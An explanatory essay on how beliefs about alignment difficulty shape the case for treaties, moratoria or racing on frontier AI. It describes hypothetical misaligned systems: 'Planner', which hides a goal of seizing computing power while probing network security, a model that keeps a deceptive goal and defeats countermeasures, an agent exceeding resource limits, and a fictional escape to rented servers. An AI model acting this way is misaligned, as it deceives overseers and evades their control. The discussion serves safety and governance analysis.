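# How beliefs about alignment difficulty change the case for global AI coordination

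## What alignment difficulty means and what states might agree to

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some researchers and campaigners want states to jointly slow, limit or halt the development of these systems, while others oppose this. Much of the disagreement comes from an underlying one about alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are.

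Beliefs about how hard alignment is affect whether states should sign a treaty, mostly because they determine what states should fear. If alignment is easy, a government that builds very capable AI gets a tool that obeys it, and its main worry is that a rival will get the tool first. If alignment is very hard, it hardly matters who finishes first, because nobody will be able to control the AI.

The concern in the hard case is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, judged from evidence published before December 2025 that AI systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

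### Obeying the operator and having good values

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a narrow definition that many others have since adopted or argued with. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) wrote that an AI is aligned with an operator if it "is trying to do what" the operator wants it to do. The definition covers the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys apples because he wrongly believes his employer likes them is still aligned, since he was trying to buy what she wanted. Christiano also distinguished alignment from control in general. Locking a system in a very secure box might stop it from causing trouble, but would not change its aims.

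His definition leaves out the question of which aims are good. Hou and Green (2023) put that question at the centre of *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*. They ask what moral values or principles, if any, people should encode in AI, and they consider this separately for individuals, organisations, nations and the world, with values at each level affecting the others. The difference between the two problems matters for treaties, because a government could order a system that is perfectly aligned with its operators to attack a neighbour. No laboratory result would settle whose values should govern, and a state might want rules about that even if the narrow problem of aligning a system with its operators were solved. However, people who argue that alignment is easy or hard usually mean the narrow problem.

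*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) defines alignment difficulty as the complexity and effort required to guide a system's behaviour, objectives and decisions well enough to deal with the risks from unaligned AI. On a strict reading, "well enough" requires a technique that keeps working however intelligent the system becomes. On a weaker reading, it requires only a technique that can align a system capable of reducing the danger itself, for example by doing further alignment research or strengthening cyber defence. Two people who agree on every fact about present systems may still disagree widely about how difficult alignment is, because only one of them requires a technique that scales indefinitely.

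A September 2024 follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, breaks the difficulty into three parts: the architecture of the AI system, the tasks it must perform to make the world safer, and the amount and complexity of the feedback needed to make it perform them as intended. Opinions on the last two tend to correlate, because someone who expects alignment to be hard also fears the unaligned systems that other people will build, and so thinks an aligned system would need to do something drastic to protect against them.

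### Three scenarios and ten levels

*Core views on AI safety* (2023), by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, is an early statement of the three-way division into easy, moderate and very hard. It describes a spectrum from very easy to impossible and splits it into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. The post names reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes it towards the answers they prefer, and Constitutional AI, in which a model does much of the rating according to written principles. The main risks are then misuse, automation and shifts in power between countries. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, and avoiding it takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort, which can succeed. In the pessimistic scenario,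 safety is essentially unsolvable, and people must not develop or deploy very advanced AI.

The company builds these systems itself, yet it said that in the last case its role would be to gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent disaster, and to warn the world's institutions so that they could act to stop the development of dangerous AI. In a "near-pessimistic" world, it said, the collective effort might go into safety research, with AI progress halted in the meantime.

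Martin based his finer scale on an informal version by the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah, who had compared the possible difficulty of alignment to projects ranging from building a steam engine to solving P vs. NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics. For each of the ten levels, Martin names the technique that would be enough to align very powerful AI.

| Level | What would be enough | Band |
|---|---|---|
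| 1 | Nothing special; systems follow the common-sense meaning of their instructions | Easy |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, done diligently | Easy |
| 3 | Constitutional AI, which adds AI feedback to human feedback | Easy |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: methods for supervising work that unaided people cannot judge | Moderate |
| 5 | Scalable oversight, improved with research done by AI systems | Moderate |
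| 6 | Oversight that also uses interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal processes | Moderate |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems, to learn how misalignment arises | Moderate |
| 8 | A theory worked out in advance, because experiments are unsafe or come too late | Very hard |
| 9 | A new paradigm in place of deep learning, the method behind all current frontier systems | Very hard |
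| 10 | Nothing; aligning a superintelligence is impossible in principle | Very hard |

Developers already use the techniques at levels 1 to 3, while those at levels 4 to 7 are experimental. At level 8 and above, alignment needs a fundamentally new approach or has no solution. Anthropic's near-pessimistic scenario corresponds roughly to levels 8 and 9 and its pessimistic one roughly to level 10, so the "very hard" band covers both. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

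The scale only ranks the levels, and the steps between them are uneven. Martin suspects big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8. He also says some of his ordering may be wrong, since interpretability, for example, might be easier than scalable oversight. The breaks between the bands rest on two disputed assumptions. Above level 3, he assumes that a system which understands its situation and gets perfect scores from human judges has probably learned to produce what the judges like instead of what they intended. Above level 7, he assumes a "sharp left turn", alignment researcher Nate Soares's term for a sudden gain in capability that makes earlier alignment techniques obsolete.

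At level 2, AI systems fail in much the way ordinary software does. The 2024 follow-up describes a real case in which an AI system for automated research tried to get around limits on its processor use and download software libraries without authorisation. Its designers had in effect told it to complete research without telling it to limit its use of resources. It did not try to hide what it was doing, and they caught it. Quick fixes for such problems usually work at the easy levels, and incident reports and ordinary regulation can be enough if progress is not too fast. A developer can still cause a catastrophe at these levels by giving a powerful system a crude goal, such as raising a company's share price, and failing to monitor it.

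Level 6 is stranger. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* imagines a system called Planner that writes factory schedules. Through some quirk of training it has acquired a goal of its own, to get hold of as much computing power as possible. Its schedules are excellent and people trust it, while it uses a little spare capacity to study the factory's network security and waits until it can be certain of taking over more machines. Offering it a small prize in a test would reveal nothing, because it is prepared to wait for the large one. Better examiners will not catch Planner either, and its owners would have to look inside it. (At level 4 better examiners would be enough. There a system tells the overseer what he wants to hear only when it can get away with it for the moment, and more searching supervision brings this out.)

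At level 8, a company in the same article spends years perfecting methods that stop deceptive behaviour in every system up to human-level intelligence. After the company applies them to its most advanced system and deploys it, the system turns out to have kept a deceptive goal and learned to defeat the countermeasures that worked on its predecessors. All the earlier evidence was sound, but it came from a different kind of system. The company also gets no second attempt, because a misaligned system this capable could resist correction or do irreversible harm.

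If alignment difficulty is at level 2, an inspector from a treaty body could do useful work with good behavioural tests. At level 6, the inspector would need access to the model's internals and tools that researchers are still developing. At level 8, a misaligned model might pass every test.

### Forms of agreement, from lightest to heaviest

"International coordination" covers very different demands on a state. In rising order of weight:

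1. Information sharing: the state contributes experts and evidence to a common picture of the risks, and keeps its policy in its own hands.
2. Common standards: it holds its developers to tests and documents that other states also require, such as a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a given system is safe enough to train or deploy.
3. Prohibited capabilities: it bans AI systems that can do certain things, for instance copy themselves to other computers without permission, and it has to go looking for violations.
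4. A coordinated slowdown: for a limited time it keeps its developers below an agreed pace while safety research continues, and lets others check.
5. A halt, or moratorium: it stops development beyond some level with no fixed end date, and forgoes whatever lies beyond.
6. A joint project: it moves frontier work, with the chips and the researchers, into an institution that no single state commands.

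States already practise the lightest forms of coordination. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report*, which makes no specific policy recommendations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists shared scientific priorities, including assessing loss-of-control risk and building secure infrastructure for evaluations. Neither limits what any country may build. Common standards can also rest on voluntary pledges. The heavier forms are hard to imagine without binding rules, meaning legal obligations that states accept and somebody checks and enforces.

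A limit on the size of new training runs can slow AI development if it is mild or stop it if it is strict. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates this with a fictional story set in the late 2020s, in which a frontier system escapes its security measures and copies itself to rented servers. Countries delete every copy, take the episode as a warning, and agree to such a limit. Mild and strict limits would need much the same methods for counting chips and inspecting data centres, so a state that accepts those methods for a slowdown has also accepted most of what a halt needs.

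According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), most proposals to limit frontier AI expect the limits to end, since broad restrictions also give up AI's benefits. Finke finds two approaches to enforcement in the literature. One resembles other treaties, with sanctions for violators or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. In the other, which he considers more favourable, signatories jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any one of them can stop development by withholding its key.

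The joint project ranks above the halt because, in its strongest version, every national programme closes and one common programme continues. Convergence Analysis, a research group on AI risk, points to a precedent in Bertrand Russell's proposals after Hiroshima. Russell wanted an international authority "with the sole power to make the new bombs". States would hand over their existing bombs and factories, and the authority would control all uranium and have armed forces to guard what it held. Russell did not expect to achieve this by persuasion. He thought the United States could use its temporary monopoly on the bomb to force other states to join, with one or two short wars if necessary.

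### Three things "hard" can mean

People who say that alignment is hard may mean that it needs more time, that it needs better evidence, or that current methods cannot achieve it. These claims have different consequences for a treaty, but people arguing about coordination often switch between them.

If researchers know roughly how to solve alignment but have not finished the work, difficulty is the amount of work left, and it has to be done before the systems that need it arrive. A slowdown then helps directly, and one can sensibly ask how many months or years it should last. The amount of work is very uncertain. According to *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, progress takes steeply more effort at higher levels of its difficulty scale, partly because researchers cannot yet observe the worst failures and have to practise on toy models that may not resemble them. But if AI systems could do the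 alignment research, a short pause might suffice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addresses this objection but does not accept it, on the grounds that the field has made little progress. Its terms allow for a long halt.

An alignment technique may work before anyone can show that it does. The *International AI Safety Report* says that developers cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, that test results do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. A ten-year pause that produced no better tests would leave governments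 no better able to tell whether a technique works. They would need access to the systems, a science of evaluation, and a body with the authority to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

Here a halt may even hinder safety research. Anthropic argued in the same post that many of the most serious problems might arise only in near-human-level systems, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so research confined to weaker ones would miss important problems and methods. If that is right, halting development would also keep researchers from gathering much of the evidence they need. People at the top of Martin's scale reply that evidence from weaker systems does not carry over to stronger ones anyway, and that collecting it mainly creates false confidence. The two sides disagree about whether the sharp left turn is real, which nobody could test safely if it were.

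The last claim is that present methods will never be enough. At level 9, no further work on deep learning would help, so extra time is useful only if researchers spend it looking for a different approach. Nobody can predict when they will find one, so an agreement with a fixed expiry date makes little sense. At level 10, no approach would work, and the only safe agreement is a permanent one. A government that mistook "this approach cannot work" for "we need five more years" would sign a treaty with an expiry date when it needed one without.

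Few people are certain which of these situations they are in. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* represents opinions about difficulty as probability distributions over the ten levels. The stated views of many AI companies put most of the probability at the easy end, with some chance of extreme difficulty, while advocates of a pause put most of it near the hard end. Some alignment researchers have two peaks, one at each end, which puts them in the most awkward position. Martin notes that strategies that are strongly beneficial in an easy world can be catastrophic in a hard one. Anthropic's rule for this uncertainty was to assume that we may be in a pessimistic or near-pessimistic world until there is sufficient evidence to the contrary. That rule is demanding for a company, and would be more so for a state that suspects its rivals of following a different one.

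## How the preferred strategy shifts with alignment difficulty

In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) compared three broad strategies. They tried to work out how the choice between them changes with the time left before transformative AI arrives and with the difficulty of alignment, across the whole ten-level scale. By transformative AI they mean systems that could fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task.

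### The three strategies

Cooperative Development is the strategy closest to what Western governments already do. States regulate at home and cooperate abroad so that trustworthy developers stay ahead of careless ones, and those developers use their lead to build aligned AI for defence, such as better protection against cyberattacks and engineered viruses. Dangerous capabilities will probably still spread eventually under this strategy, so the aim is to have the defences ready first. It calls for the lighter forms of agreement, mainly information sharing and common standards. The paper lists Paul Christiano, Anthropic and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, among its supporters.

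Under Strategic Advantage, the United States, perhaps with allies, nationalises or nearly nationalises its AI companies and races to build aligned transformative AI before anyone else. This requires no agreement with rivals, and the United States might also hold them back with export controls or cyber operations. If the plan works, one accountable power dominates AI and keeps dangerous systems out of other hands. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued for this strategy because he thinks transformative AI is near and the pressure to race is too strong to avoid.

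Under a Global Moratorium, states jointly slow or stop frontier development above some level of capability by limiting the computing power used for training and controlling sales of advanced chips. Development is expected to resume once safeguards exist. *A Narrow Path*, one such plan, calls for a 20-year moratorium.

The authors' first priority is avoiding extinction and futures in which suffering outweighs everything good. Their second is avoiding permanent authoritarian rule, and their third is leaving room for moral and political progress. By these criteria, the inherent drawback of Strategic Advantage is that it concentrates power in one project that somebody could corrupt, while a moratorium gives up technology that might be hugely beneficial. The authors think Cooperative Development has the fewest dangers of its own, so they treat it as the default wherever it can work.

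### The map

Martin, Bullock and Katzke present their results as a heat map. They call timelines short if transformative AI is under 5 years away, medium if it is 5 to 20 years away, and long beyond that. In simplified form, their preferences are:

| Alignment | Short timeline | Medium timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if the timeline is extremely short | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
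| Moderate | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative Development with stronger institutions, or Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative Development |

If alignment is easy and timelines are long or medium, AI poses control problems much like those of other powerful technologies, and regulators can learn as they go. Racing early would only speed up AI progress and provoke an arms race, without securing the lead any sooner. On short timelines, there is less to lose by accelerating. Powerful systems could also reach malicious users before society has adapted, and a single dominant power could contain that threat.

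The exception in the easy row matters most for international agreements. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, about three years after they were writing, the authors lean towards a moratorium even if alignment is easy. They expect transformative AI to invent at least some technologies that help attackers more than defenders. An attacker needs only a working tool, while defences have to spread through the whole of society by legal and consensual means, which takes years. A careless developer might also deploy an unaligned system even though the methods for aligning it exist, or would exist with a little more time. The authors rule out Cooperative Development in this case because the incentives to race or defect are too strong. In an earlier article on the ten levels, Martin argues that misuse of aligned transformative AI is a relatively bigger problem the easier alignment is, because the danger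 of misuse does not depend on how hard the AI was to align.

If alignment is moderately hard and transformative AI is more than 20 years away, Cooperative Development may still work, since researchers have decades to improve their understanding. The best strategy is less clear on medium timelines. AI systems may pretend to be aligned, so ordinary technology regulation may fail, and governments need institutions that can react quickly to ambiguous evidence. The authors think there is time to build such institutions. But they also say the case for nationalisation extends to longer timelines at levels 5 and 6, because regulators may never instil enough rigour in several competing companies, whereas a central project can do as much alignment research as it wants during frontier development. On short timelines they prefer either Strategic Advantage or a moratorium, depending on the exact difficulty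 and other assumptions. They say moderate difficulty needs the most further work.

If alignment is very hard, Strategic Advantage loses its purpose because any transformative AI would seek power for its own ends. The authors therefore describe progress as a "suicide race" in which it does not matter who wins. A moratorium is then the only viable strategy unless timelines are long. If transformative AI is decades away, the authors again prefer Cooperative Development, because researchers may find a safer kind of AI in the meantime and a moratorium campaign could use up its political capital long before the critical moment.

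In the paper, Strategic Advantage matters more when alignment is easier, but it is also the favoured strategy on somewhat short timelines "as alignment gets harder". Both can be true, because the comparison is different in each case. Strategic Advantage looks better than a moratorium when alignment is easier, since the winner of the race will be able to control what it has built. It looks better than Cooperative Development as alignment goes from easy to moderate, since common standards may no longer be enough. So the need for an agreement with rivals does not rise steadily with difficulty. A state with four years left might want no agreement if alignment is easy, be torn if it is moderately hard, and need a halt if it is very hard. With two years left, it might want a halt in all three cases.

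### Boundaries and assumptions

The paper is inconsistent about the boundaries of its difficulty and timeline bands. It defines levels 4 to 7 of Martin's scale as moderate, but it treats level 4 as easy when discussing Cooperative Development and counts only levels 5 and 6 as moderate when discussing Strategic Advantage. This leaves the classification of level 7 unclear. The summary favours a moratorium if alignment is very hard and timelines are short or moderate, which should mean anything up to 20 years, but a later passage says under ten years. A government that expects very hard alignment and transformative AI in 15 years would therefore get a clear recommendation from the summary but not from the later passage.

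People also move between timeline bands as time passes. Someone who in December 2024 expected transformative AI at the end of 2031 was in the medium band. If their forecast stays the same, by December 2026 they are at the edge of the short band.

The comparison rests on three large assumptions. The first is that all three strategies are feasible in principle, which includes assuming that China might negotiate in good faith, that states can coordinate to slow AI, especially after strong evidence of danger, and that regulators can require meaningful tests of alignment. The authors do not think the strategies are equally feasible. They rank Cooperative Development as the easiest to enact, followed by Strategic Advantage and then a moratorium, but they leave this ranking out of the map. A moratorium can therefore appear in a cell where nobody could negotiate one. The authors acknowledge a version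 of this problem when they note that fast AI progress strengthens the reasons for a moratorium but shortens the time to reach consensus and set up enforcement.

The second assumption is that the reader starts out roughly indifferent between the strategies. The authors admit this is unrealistic and use it to isolate the effect of difficulty and time. The map therefore shows which strategies a belief about alignment should make someone favor more, not which strategy they should choose overall. Someone who rejects Strategic Advantage because it might start a world war can still reject it, but should be somewhat less opposed if they think alignment is easy and time is short.

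The map also assumes that harder alignment generally goes with an advantage for attackers, because it makes reliable defensive AI harder to build and unaligned AI more of a threat. Some of the push towards a moratorium therefore comes from beliefs about attack and defence as well as about alignment difficulty. Someone who thought alignment was moderately hard but defence strong would have less reason to move towards a halt than the map suggests.

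There are also more than three possible strategies. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues later compared nine in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, rating each for feasibility and for its effect on three risks: takeover by misaligned AI, war caused by AI competition, and the concentration of power in a small group. They think the choice among the nine depends on uncertainties such as the pace of AI progress and how far AI will transform relations between states, so two people who agree about alignment may still value a policy differently. For instance, they think extending the US lead over China looks less valuable to someone who wants to preserve an international balance of power.

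### The objection from uncertainty

The third assumption is that the difficulty of alignment is known. Each cell gives the best strategy for someone certain of being in that cell, but nobody has that certainty.

A reader objected in the comments on the article that Cooperative Development is the right choice only if alignment is easy "with extremely high probability". Given even a modest chance that alignment is hard, the reader argued, a moratorium is better because misalignment would be so much worse than a moratorium. The reader made an exception for people who think a moratorium might permanently prevent anyone from building friendly AI. Supporting Strategic Advantage takes still more confidence, because its supporters have to believe that alignment is easy, that their side will win the race, and that the world is better off if it does.

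Martin accepted much of this. He replied that the preferences in the article are conditional statements, and that a model using full probability distributions over difficulty and timelines would probably favour a moratorium more heavily. But he did not accept that delay is the only downside of trying for one. A state that pushes for a moratorium could lose its lead, and somebody else could then build a catastrophically misaligned AI that the state could have defended against. He considered that downside just as large. He called a half-successful moratorium the worst of all worlds, provided alignment is feasible. According to the article, a partial slowdown may hold back the most advanced and cautious developers more than the others, destroying the lead that both other strategies depend on. A moratorium is also less likely to be adopted than the alternatives, so a campaign for one is more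 likely to end this way.

Another reader doubted that limits on large training runs would achieve much even if states adopted them. This reader thought the limits might delay dangerous AI by a year or two, until researchers found algorithms efficient enough to build it on personal computers. The first reader expected finding such algorithms to take many years. If it takes only a year or two, a moratorium helps less, however hard alignment is.

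Under uncertainty, Martin, Bullock and Katzke advise leaning towards Cooperative Development where circumstances allow, because it is the easiest strategy to abandon. A state can turn it into a moratorium by gradually tightening controls on frontier models, or switch to racing. Leaving Strategic Advantage is much harder, since rivals will have joined the race and lost trust. A moratorium can give way to Cooperative Development, but if chips keep improving during the moratorium, lifting the limits could cause a sudden jump in capability as developers run new algorithms on much faster hardware. Moving from a moratorium to Strategic Advantage seems infeasible to them.

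This advice works best if evidence about difficulty arrives early enough to act on. At the hard levels it may not.

### A worked example with mixed beliefs

Martin and the first reader disagree partly about quantities. The figures below are invented to illustrate this. They show the chance of a catastrophe if states race and the chance if states run a slowdown that works.

| If alignment is | Risk under racing | Risk under a working slowdown |
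|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 2% |
| Moderate | 30% | 10% |
| Very hard | 95% | 70% |

A government might put 50 percent on alignment being easy, 35 percent on moderate and 15 percent on very hard. Its risk of catastrophe would be 0.50 × 2 + 0.35 × 30 + 0.15 × 95, or 25.75 percent, under racing and 1 + 3.5 + 10.5, or 15 percent, under the slowdown. The slowdown is therefore worth having if the harms it adds, such as a chance of war over enforcement, are less bad than a 10.75 percentage point increase in the risk of catastrophe.

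This government thinks easy alignment is the most likely single case, and if it considered only that case, it would be right to race. The benefit of slowing down comes entirely from the less likely cases, with moderate difficulty contributing 7 points and very hard alignment contributing 3.75.

A more optimistic government might hold beliefs of 90, 8 and 2 percent. It would then face a 6.1 percent risk from racing and a 4.0 percent risk from the slowdown, a difference of 2.1 points. The first reader's argument is still partly right, because the 10 percent of belief outside the easy case accounts for 4.3 of the 6.1 points of risk under racing. But an agreement is now worthwhile only if the harm it causes is smaller than the 2.1-point difference. If enforcing it adds a 3 percent chance of an equally terrible outcome, this government should refuse, while the first should still sign.

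Knowing the total risk is also not enough to choose a strategy. A government certain that alignment is moderately hard faces a 30 percent risk if it races. One that assigns a 70 percent probability to alignment being easy and 30 percent to it being very hard, like the researchers whose beliefs have two peaks, faces almost the same risk, 29.9 percent. A slowdown reduces the first government's risk by 20 points but the second's by only 7.5, because the second thinks alignment is probably easy, and in these figures a slowdown makes no difference in that case. Asking someone for their overall probability of catastrophe would therefore not show which government's beliefs are closer to theirs.

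The row for easy alignment also assumes that racing adds no risk, which is contestable. Suppose a developer in a hurry skips even the easy safety work, or misuse spreads too fast, so that racing carries a 10 percent risk in the easy case while the slowdown keeps it at 2 percent. The optimistic government's margin then rises from 2.1 to 9.3 points. The same reasoning puts a moratorium in the easy row of the map when time is very short.

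Martin questions the assumption behind these figures that a slowdown would work, which requires rival states to hold back as well. Suppose the attempt has only a one in four chance of working and otherwise leaves the world worse off than racing would have. For the government with beliefs of 50, 35 and 15, the expected gain then falls to about 2.7 points before counting the harm from failure. If a failed attempt adds more than about 3.6 points of risk, the government should not try, even though it believes there is a 50% chance that alignment is not easy.

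## If AI is controllable: the case against binding limits

A government that expects to keep control of advanced AI gains little from a treaty limiting the technology. Opponents of binding limits argue that developers can shape AI systems through training and correct them when they go wrong, so a catastrophic loss of control is unlikely. Rules strict enough to have an effect, they argue, would require intrusive enforcement, delay useful technology and give an advantage to any state that ignored them. And because states do not normally halt new technologies, they argue that people who want to halt AI have to show that doing so would clearly do more good than harm.

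People believe AI can be controlled for two different reasons. Some think training gives AI systems good aims. Others have little faith in training and rely on safeguards built around the system.

### Control through training

*AI is easy to control* (2023), by the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, defends training as a way to control AI and puts the risk of catastrophe at about 1 percent. Its main argument is that an AI is a "white box", because a neural network is a computer program and its developers can read and change every number in it. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change to each number would affect the system's score on whatever the developers choose to measure. Gradient descent then adjusts all the numbers slightly to raise the score, and the two steps repeat until the score stops improving.

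People have only weak tools for reading and shaping one another's minds. Brain scans pick up only blood flow and coarse electrical activity, implanted electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and parents rely on examples, rewards and punishments. Yet most children absorb the values of their culture fairly well. Belrose reasons that if such weak tools work on people, much stronger ones should work on machines. She also points to the brain's own reward system, which changes neural connections directly. Its signals are simple enough for genes to encode, yet it reliably gives people empathy, parental instincts and a desire for revenge.

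Pope and Belrose apply the same argument to an AI that hides its intentions. A child can behave well only when a parent is looking, but gradient descent adjusts the internal workings that produce an AI's behaviour. Secret plotting does nothing to raise the score, so training should tend to remove the workings that support it.

This works only for plots that affect the score. One reader of Belrose's work objected that researchers cannot yet distinguish a model that behaves well in any reasonable environment from one that has learned to behave well in training but would turn on people elsewhere. Answering a different critic in the same discussion, Belrose wrote that developers clearly can steer behaviour in training, and that the question is whether this carries over to new situations, as evidence from language models so far suggests it does. So the premise that AI is controllable is partly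 a forecast about how systems will behave in conditions they haven't been trained for.

*Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* separately objects that white-box training needs a target. Parents do not have to write down everything they value, because a child already wants similar things and is unlikely to be brilliant at gaming the rewards. The developers of a superintelligence would need a goal that remained safe when a far more capable system pursued it, and nobody knows how to specify one. Other critics noted that having access to a model's internal numbers is very different from understanding them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, went further in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, writing that he would remain pessimistic even if controllable AI had an easy technical solution, because competition and failures of coordination could still lead to a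 takeover.

### Control from outside the system

*AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, presents the version of this view that people argue about most in 2026. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that capable systems must therefore become powerful. Their approach is to stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power in the first place, whereas alignment researchers try to make powerful systems safe. It therefore does not depend on training.

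Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical about model alignment. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but these refusals are brittle, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they always will be, because a model usually lacks the context it would need. A request for a persuasive email, for example, can look the same whether it is for marketing or for fraud. They prefer methods from older branches of engineering: audits, real-time monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, designs that make actions reversible, and "least privilege", which gives a system only the access its task requires. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can also monitor more capable ones. They do not want a person to approve every action, because that person would either approve actions without checking them or lose business to a less careful competitor.

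They argue that the way organisations normally adopt technology is a further safeguard. If someone sent a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. No organisation would put such a system in charge of anything important, because a system has to prove reliable on small tasks before it gets large ones.

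Deception is the hard case, because a system like Planner, the imaginary factory scheduler that does excellent work while it waits for its chance, would pass every trial of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an important engineering problem to address during development and throughout deployment. They expect better AI to make deception easier to detect too, and note that defenders can examine a system's internals and protect infrastructure outside it.

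How far to trust these defences depends on another of their claims, that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. They predicted, for example, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If the claim is wrong, outside control weakens quickly, because a very persuasive system could win over the auditors and monitors.

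They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the matter. The comparison supports more research, as they intend. But unlike measuring an asteroid's orbit, studying misalignment could increase the danger, because finding out whether a very capable AI would deceive its overseers may require someone to build it.

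### Who has to prove what

Belrose made the case against a pause in an essay for a 2023 online debate on pausing AI, where much of the argument in its present form originated. Because governments do not pause most new technologies, she wrote, advocates of a moratorium should have to show that its benefits significantly outweigh its harms. She expected a pause to make catastrophe more likely by sending research underground and to countries with looser rules, and by confining alignment researchers to weaker models. Whether those researchers need frontier models is disputed.

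Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on the same side for a different reason. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They do not accept estimates of AI risk as a substitute for agreement, because no past events resemble an AI catastrophe closely enough to supply a base rate, and nobody has a precise model of how one would happen. In their view, a government that assigns probabilities to easy, moderate and very hard alignment and then calculates the risk under each policy is relying on personal hunches. They recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

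The principle is attractive, but it does not settle who is imposing something on whom, because a reasonable person can also reject being exposed to a small risk of extinction by a company they have no say in. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, says in a March 2026 essay that a developer whose failure might kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and have a neutral third party certify it. Whether people want the regulator to justify intervening or the developer to justify the risk will depend on whether they see AI development as ordinary business or as a hazard to third parties.

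The newest statement of the view is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly but thinks its dangers are abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), set out what makes an intervention extraordinary:

- It acts on harms that people expect but that have not yet occurred.
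- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for those harms, such as companies whose products criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses normal government through emergency declarations or executive orders.

Acting on anticipated harm, restricting people who have done nothing wrong, and bypassing normal government each add to the justification an intervention needs. A treaty capping AI development would do the first two, but it need not do the third. A treaty that a legislature has debated and ratified has more democratic legitimacy than an executive order, so part of the objection applies more to domestic emergency measures than to binding international agreements.

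They also list international cooperation among the measures that would help whether or not AI turns out to be normal, alongside transparency duties, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. But they oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many people or states can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models and bans on releasing their weights, the numbers needed to run them. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* argues more harshly that governments are poor stewards of AI risk altogether, because their rules tend to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense.

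It is harder to tell what companies and governments believe, because the argument against binding limits also serves their interests. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, some opponents of California's 2024 AI safety bill were self-interested companies, while others were scholars and advocates of progress who thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a different argument in 2024. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in AI, block its adversaries' access to chips and eventually draw other countries in by sharing the benefits. His argument is about who should lead, and someone who thought alignment was fairly hard could also make it.

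The US government's conduct is similarly ambiguous. By May 2026 it had restricted exports of advanced chips, which limits its rivals, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still find no concrete federal action on auditing or transparency at home. Those policies are equally consistent with a belief that AI is controllable and with a simple wish to win.

### The monitoring that enforcement needs

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of those weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. States could enforce the limits only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such bottleneck for AI, because the core techniques are widely known, hostile states can match the frontier within months, and models with public weights are only months behind the best closed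 ones. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would have to restrict open models, then commercial access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish.

Carlsmith sees a bottleneck in AI development, because advanced chips depend on very few companies, such as ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, and frontier training needs large data centres that use a lot of power. He supports restraint but discusses its dangers at length, which makes his account of them more useful than an opponent's.

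Some of the disagreement arises because the restrictions have different purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly discuss keeping existing capabilities away from criminals and terrorists. Once a leading company has trained a model, imitators catch up, and export controls delay them by only a few months. An agreement among the leading states would prevent the model they imitate from being trained in the first place. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is therefore strong against restrictions that one state adopts alone, but weaker against a limit that also binds the leaders.

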